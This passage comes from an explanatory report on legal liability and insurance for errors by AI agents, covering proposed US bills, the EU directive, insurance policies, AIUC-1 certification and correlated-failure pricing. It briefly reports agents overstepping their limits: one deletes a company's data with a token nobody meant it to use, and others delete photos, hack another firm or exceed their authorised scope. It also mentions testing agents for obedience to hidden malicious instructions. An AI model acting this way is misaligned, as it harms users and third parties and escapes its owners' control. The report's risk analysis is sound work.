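The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Other deployers could leave the case if the developer was part of it and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability between developers and deployers unenforceable, which could invalidate caps set at 12 months' fees. It is less clear whether a company like PocketOS could sue under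 the bill. The main section's heading mentions harm to businesses, but the Senate Judiciary Committee lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue.

Bexis (2025) notes that the AI LEAD Act contains no separate claim for a manufacturing defect. A claimant harmed by one bad run in 1,000 would therefore probably have to argue that the agent's design was defective or that the whole product was unreasonably dangerous. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says that a court could infer a defect from the kind of incident, without proof of a specific flaw. That would help a family if an agent deleted the family's photos for no apparent reason.

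The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the main federal hacking statute and carry criminal and civil penalties. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used a valid token. The bill is based on fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

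Trahan's draft comes closest to helping the people whose documents Alice's agent exposed, since they may be unable to prove carelessness. The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill also apply to total harm over 12 months, so many smaller losses could add up to a catastrophe. If 20,000 shops used the same refund agent and each had a 10% chance a year of a $500,000 error, their losses would average $1 billion a year. Even then, the losses would count only if a court treated lost money as property damage.

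### The case for strict liability

Supporters argue that victims can't get the evidence to prove carelessness. To win a negligence claim, the family would have to show which tests a reasonable provider would have run and that those tests would have prevented the deletion. Under the directive, the family has to show only that the agent was unsafe and that this caused the loss, so even a provider that tested diligently would have to pay.

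The withdrawn EU proposal tried to solve the problem of evidence through disclosure and presumptions, without abandoning fault. That approach works when a firm was careless and the proof is in its files, but it doesn't help when nobody was careless. Product liability also leaves a serious problem of proof, because the parties may argue at length about whether one error in 1,000 is a defect. The Future of Life Institute regards proof of a defect as a significant hurdle, and its model bill doesn't require such proof.

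The second argument for strict liability is that it gives providers an incentive to prevent harm. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, several senators argued that liability would encourage firms to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Suppose 20,000 households each run the file-tidying agent 50 times a year. In those million runs, it deletes photos about 1,000 times and causes €400,000 in losses. A recycle bin would cost the provider €100,000 a year and prevent 90% of those losses. If the provider has to pay for every deletion, adding the bin saves it €260,000 a year, and no court needs to decide whether leaving the bin out was careless.

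The incentive disappears if too few people claim. If only one family in ten claims its €400, the provider pays €40,000 a year and the recycle bin saves it €36,000, much less than the bin costs. Strict liability for small losses therefore depends on cheap procedures or group claims. The directive leaves those to other laws, while the AI LEAD Act would allow class actions.

### Careless users and open-ended exposure

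One objection is that developers would pay for their customers' carelessness. Senator Cynthia Lummis complains of "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", NBC News reported. She has proposed protecting developers from some claims when professionals use their tools, unless the developers act recklessly. The objection has some force against the AI LEAD Act, because a deployer that was careless but did not modify or intentionally misuse the system could leave the case while a solvent developer stayed in it.

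It is weaker against the directive, which lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. A family that ignored repeated warnings to install a safety update might receive less than €400. If the careless user and the victim are different people, the victim still receives full compensation. That is reasonable, because the victim had no control over the user, and the manufacturer can design its product to allow for ordinary lapses.

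Unlimited liability is a harder problem. The expected losses of €400,000 a year come to only €20 per household, which the provider could add to its price. But every household runs the same software, so one bad update could delete the photos of all 20,000 households in a day. The provider would then owe €8 million, equal to 20 years of expected losses, and the directive forbids any cap on its liability to the victims. A provider with €1 million in assets could pay each household only €50 of the €400 it was owed.

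## Insurance for agent errors

A provider that has €1 million and owes its customers €8 million needs insurance to pay them in full. Insurance can also cover losses that the law leaves with the business that suffered them, such as the shop's $500,000 refund error. But many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies, while a few newer ones sell separate cover for agents.

### What ordinary policies still cover

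General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or defames them. Older policies didn't mention AI, so they covered harm from it by default. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as any trained system that can create "content or responses", which includes the language model in an agent.

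AI exclusions can apply even when a claim has only a slight link to AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job. Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state records of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These figures count filings with state regulators, not customers' policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the large insurers that had filed exclusions by April. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

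The exclusions matter little to a shop whose agent issues refunds, because general liability insurance never covered mistaken refunds. They matter more to a firm whose agent could flood a home or falsely accuse someone of fraud.

Other policies cover parts of the risk. The table below draws on *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, and on Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

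| Policy | What it usually covers | Would it pay for the shop's $500,000 refund error? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and defamation | No, because the shop lost only money |
| Cyber | Losses after a security event, such as a break-in | Probably only if someone had hijacked the agent |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a technology company's product or service failed | Not directly, but it might pay the system provider's bill if the shop sued |
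| Directors and officers | Claims that managers ran the company badly | No, though it might cover the managers if investors sued them |

Cyber insurance is the most dependable of these for AI risks, but it has a gap when an agent does damage with access that its owner gave it. The PocketOS deletion is close to such a case. No hacker was involved and the token was valid, although nobody had meant the agent to use it. If the company was insured, its insurer could have argued that there was no security event.

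Some insurers have also added "absolute" AI exclusions to directors' policies. The insurer Berkley's version excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Fenwick warns that a firm with several policies may find that each excludes a different part of the same loss.

### Policies for agents

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It covers the business's own losses as well as claims by others. Its triggers include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). Changes in a model's behaviour over time also trigger cover.

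These triggers suit the refund agent well, but the shop would need records to use them. It can hardly prove that the agent exceeded its scope if it never wrote that scope down. The policy is also "non-admitted", which means the insurer selling it is outside the state-licensed market. If such an insurer fails, state guarantee funds usually don't pay its customers' claims.

Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, launched its first AI liability policy in April 2025. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reported Armilla's claim that the policy would have covered a case like Air Canada's if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. That condition could exclude many ordinary errors. If the refund agent normally errs on 0.5% of requests, the insurer already expects errors like one more $80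 mistake. Even the $500,000 error might not count, because one bad run in 100,000 barely changes the agent's measured performance. Armilla has since widened its policy. FF News lists cover for other people's financial losses from false statements, inaccuracies and drift, but that item does not mention the policyholder's own losses.

Liability insurance compensates others only when they have a valid claim against the policyholder. If Alice's assistant hacked Company Z and nobody was legally at fault, Company Y's liability insurance would cover Y's legal costs but owe Z nothing. Z would need a policy that covered its own losses.

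Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes between insurers over which policy should pay for an agent's error and whether the developer or the customer was at fault. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer now sell combined AI, cyber and technology cover, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss between the policies.

### AIUC-1 as a condition of cover

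The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to certification under its standard, AIUC-1, which has requirements in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that AIUC first helps an applicant fix any gaps, then tests the agent for false statements, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in its input. An independent audit follows.

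myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* gives the requirement on tool calls as it stood before the standard's April and July 2026 revisions. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, gets restricted information or makes decisions beyond its scope. Their report must describe the risks, the method, the findings and the deadlines for fixes. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* sets the same schedule for testing whether the agent makes false statements.

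The requirement on tool calls sets no maximum error rate. Based on its wording alone, an agent that fails 5% of tests and one that fails 0.1% could both comply if their owners document and deal with the failures. An insurer therefore needs the test results as well as the certificate.

The tests are also too few to measure rare errors. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. By the rule of three, 5,000 runs without an error cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.06%. At that rate, the shop would have six $500,000 errors a year. Even this estimate assumes that the scenarios resemble the shop's refund requests.

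AIUC's policy wording does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell what triggers payment and what is excluded. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from the promotional newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, lists as covered losses from false statements, data leaks, infringement of intellectual property, harmful or defamatory output and faulty tool actions. ElevenLabs, the first company with a policy backed by the certificate, announced that its voice agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". It remains unclear from these descriptions whether a shop could claim for its own overpaid refunds. The shop should get a written answer before it pays for a certificate, and should also ask whether cover continues if the supplier replaces the model between quarterly tests.

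### Minimum results and expiry dates

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes a stricter form of certificate for banks, called a Profile. Each agent's Profile states how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Those four choices determine the tests and the failure thresholds, so a firm can't pick a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

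Each Profile includes "floors", conditions the agent must meet. A failed safety floor blocks the Profile, however good the agent's average performance. If a floor required approval for refunds above $200, 9,999 correct refunds would not make up for one breach.

At the first of three levels of evidence, the firm describes its own agent. At the second, the firm tests it, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that human approvals are real. If the approval log shows that staff accept everything without reading it, the Profile must classify the agent as one that works without approval of each action. A firm can check whether staff review what they approve by occasionally inserting a wrong refund and counting how often they catch it. The result would be valuable to an insurer, which otherwise has only the customer's word on an application form.

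A Profile becomes void when a change of model could alter the behaviour that the firm tested. This is a sensible rule for evidence, but it is harsh as a condition of insurance because suppliers sometimes change models without notice, and a shop could lose its cover without knowing. A fairer policy would give the shop 30 days to retest after it learns of the change.

The draft describes a design and a plan for introducing it, but includes no claims data showing insurers that agents with a Profile cause smaller losses.

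### Pricing the refund agent

To set a premium, an insurer estimates what it will pay out in an average year and adds its costs and profit:

Premium = expected payouts / (1 − share of premium kept for costs and profit)

The refund agent makes 50 errors of $80 a year, plus an average of 0.1 errors of $500,000. A policy covering both in full would pay out $54,000 in an average year, and an insurer that keeps 30% of the premium would charge about $77,000. Covering the small errors makes little sense, since handling a claim may cost more than $80. With a $10,000 deductible, the shop would pay the first $10,000 of each loss, so the insurer would pay $490,000 for each large error and nothing for small ones. Expected payouts would fall to $49,000 a year and the premium to $70,000, nearly six times the $12,000 a year that the shop pays for the agent.

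Nobody has measured the rate of the large error, however, and the premium is proportional to it.

| Rate of the $500,000 error | Expected errors a year | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 requests | 0.01 | $7,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 requests | 0.1 | $70,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 1 | $700,000 |

A year without a large error does little to narrow the range of possible error rates, because even an agent with the highest rate in that range would have a 37% chance of handling 10,000 requests without one.

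An insurer can learn the rate of large errors faster by pooling data from many shops, but perhaps not fast enough. To estimate the rate to within 10%, with 95% confidence, it would need about 384 large errors. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 shops would produce about 100 a year, so this would take nearly four years. By then suppliers will probably have replaced their models several times. The actuary Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that even past losses are hard to learn from, because the records of what agents did are thin and their behaviour varies between runs.

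The shop can avoid most of this problem with its $5,000 daily limit on refunds. If staff notice the error within a day, the loss stays below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing, so the insurer could leave this error out of the premium without knowing how often it happens.

### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) extends this idea by pricing every action before the agent takes it. The agent has no direct access to the payment system and can only propose actions to an ordinary program. The program compares each proposal with a safe alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve. It estimates how much more the proposed action could lose and reserves that amount from a fixed budget. If too little of the budget remains, the agent gets the safe alternative.

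The reserves come with a guarantee. If the loss from action *s* exceeds its reserve with a probability of at most *α_s*, then:

P(total losses ever exceed total reserves) ≤ Σ_s α_s

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence over as many as 100 refunds a day, which allows each refund a 0.05% chance of causing a loss larger than its reserve. The agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, so the program must reserve the full $80 each time, and a $5,000 budget runs out after 62 refunds. The system therefore works just like the daily limit when refunds are identical, but it is more useful when their risks differ. If refunds with a courier's proof of return go wrong less than once in 2,000 times, the program could reserve nothing for them and keep the budget for doubtful cases.

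Chen tested the system on database changes, simulated refunds, and recorded shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. The budget needed to allow half of the agents' consequential actions varied 22-fold across the four settings. In a live test with a real database, three models caused no losses at a low budget, but this is less impressive given that the program refuses many actions when the budget is low. The models also differed in how often they retried after a refusal. This finding is more useful to insurers because it suggests that premiums should depend on the model.

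The experiments involved no real premiums or claims. Payments below a fixed threshold need no reserve, so a large error made up of many small refunds could also require none unless the program recognised them as one payment. The system does not protect against stolen credentials, and a stray token like the one in the PocketOS case would bypass it.

### A thousand claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. It expects ten claims a year, totalling $1 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is less than 0.2%, so $2 million is almost always enough to cover them.

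Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same model, and that the losses come from a fault that appears in one year out of 100 and hits every firm. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $100 million in the other. It has to hold or borrow that money in advance. If investors charge 8% a year for putting it at risk, the annual cost is $8 million, or $8,000 per firm on top of the $1,000 expected loss. With independent failures and $2 million in reserve, the extra cost would be $160 per firm.

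Real risks probably fall between these extremes. With *n* firms, a yearly probability of loss *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two firms, the standard deviation of the number of claims is:

√( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

| Correlation between firms | Average claims a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a few years of claims, triples the standard deviation. Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem, because at that correlation the share of firms with a claim has a standard deviation of about one percentage point however many firms the insurer adds, and the average share is only 1%.

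Many agents can fail together in several ways. The product changes that made Anthropic's coding agent worse in spring 2026 affected many customers at once. Hsu and colleagues point to platforms on which a bank's staff build thousands of agents. On such a platform, a tool compromised by an attacker or a template that grants too much access would affect every agent without showing up in any single agent's Profile.

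An insurer can spread its customers across models. With four models and 250 firms on each, a fault in one model would cost $25 million. But agents on different models may share a cloud host or a payment tool, so the insurer would need to know what each customer's agent depends on. The insurer could also cap its payout for any one fault. A $10 million cap would keep it solvent, but if a fault hit all 1,000 firms, each would get $10,000 towards a $100,000 loss. According to Claims Journal, some in the industry are discussing exclusions for failures of a shared model or platform. Such exclusions would remove cover for the failures that firms can do least to prevent.

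### Insurers as private regulators

AIUC's founder told Fortune (2025) that insurance would make agents safer by rewarding safety, as it does with cars. The refund agent example supports this. If the insurer charges $70,000 to cover the agent without a daily limit and almost nothing to cover it with one, the shop will gladly spend $1,000 a year on the limit, even if no regulator requires it. The start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring a company's agents, blocking dangerous actions and insuring the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Some companies now require their suppliers to carry AI cover, which puts pressure on firms that would not otherwise have bought it.

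Insurance can also make firms less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Once the shop has full cover at a fixed price, leaving out the daily limit saves it $1,000 and costs it nothing until the policy comes up for renewal. Making the shop pay 10% of every loss would largely fix this. The limit reduces the expected annual cost of the large error by $49,500, so the shop's share of that saving would be $4,950, well above the $1,000 the limit costs. The insurer could also make the limit a condition of cover, since it is easy to check, but would find it much harder to check whether a shop tests each new model properly or reads what it approves.

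Competition may weaken an insurer's demands. Testudo, another firm selling AI cover, planned to offer it without "invasive, time-consuming audits", as Big "I" put it. That will appeal to customers, and a stricter insurer may lose business for years before the first large claims show which approach was right. AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, helps firms meet it and tests them. It also offers the insurance, according to Fortune (2025), so it could gain by letting more agents qualify, unless it shares in the losses. Using a separately paid auditor and giving the insurer access to the test results would reduce this problem.

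A shop's insurer also has little influence over the model developer. After paying a claim, it can usually sue the supplier in the shop's place, but the contract's liability cap still applies. In the earlier example, it would recover at most $12,000 of the $490,000 it had paid. It can require spending limits, backups and narrow access tokens, all of which would have helped in the cases above, but it cannot retrain the model. A developer's insurer would have more influence, but Testudo initially declined to cover developers.

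Some losses are too large for insurers to cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per company, which is 50 times the cost of the shop's worst error but only a quarter of the $100 million loss from one shared fault. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. If a fault in a widely used model cost more than insurers could pay, the firms that used it would bear the rest, and where those firms failed, their customers would.
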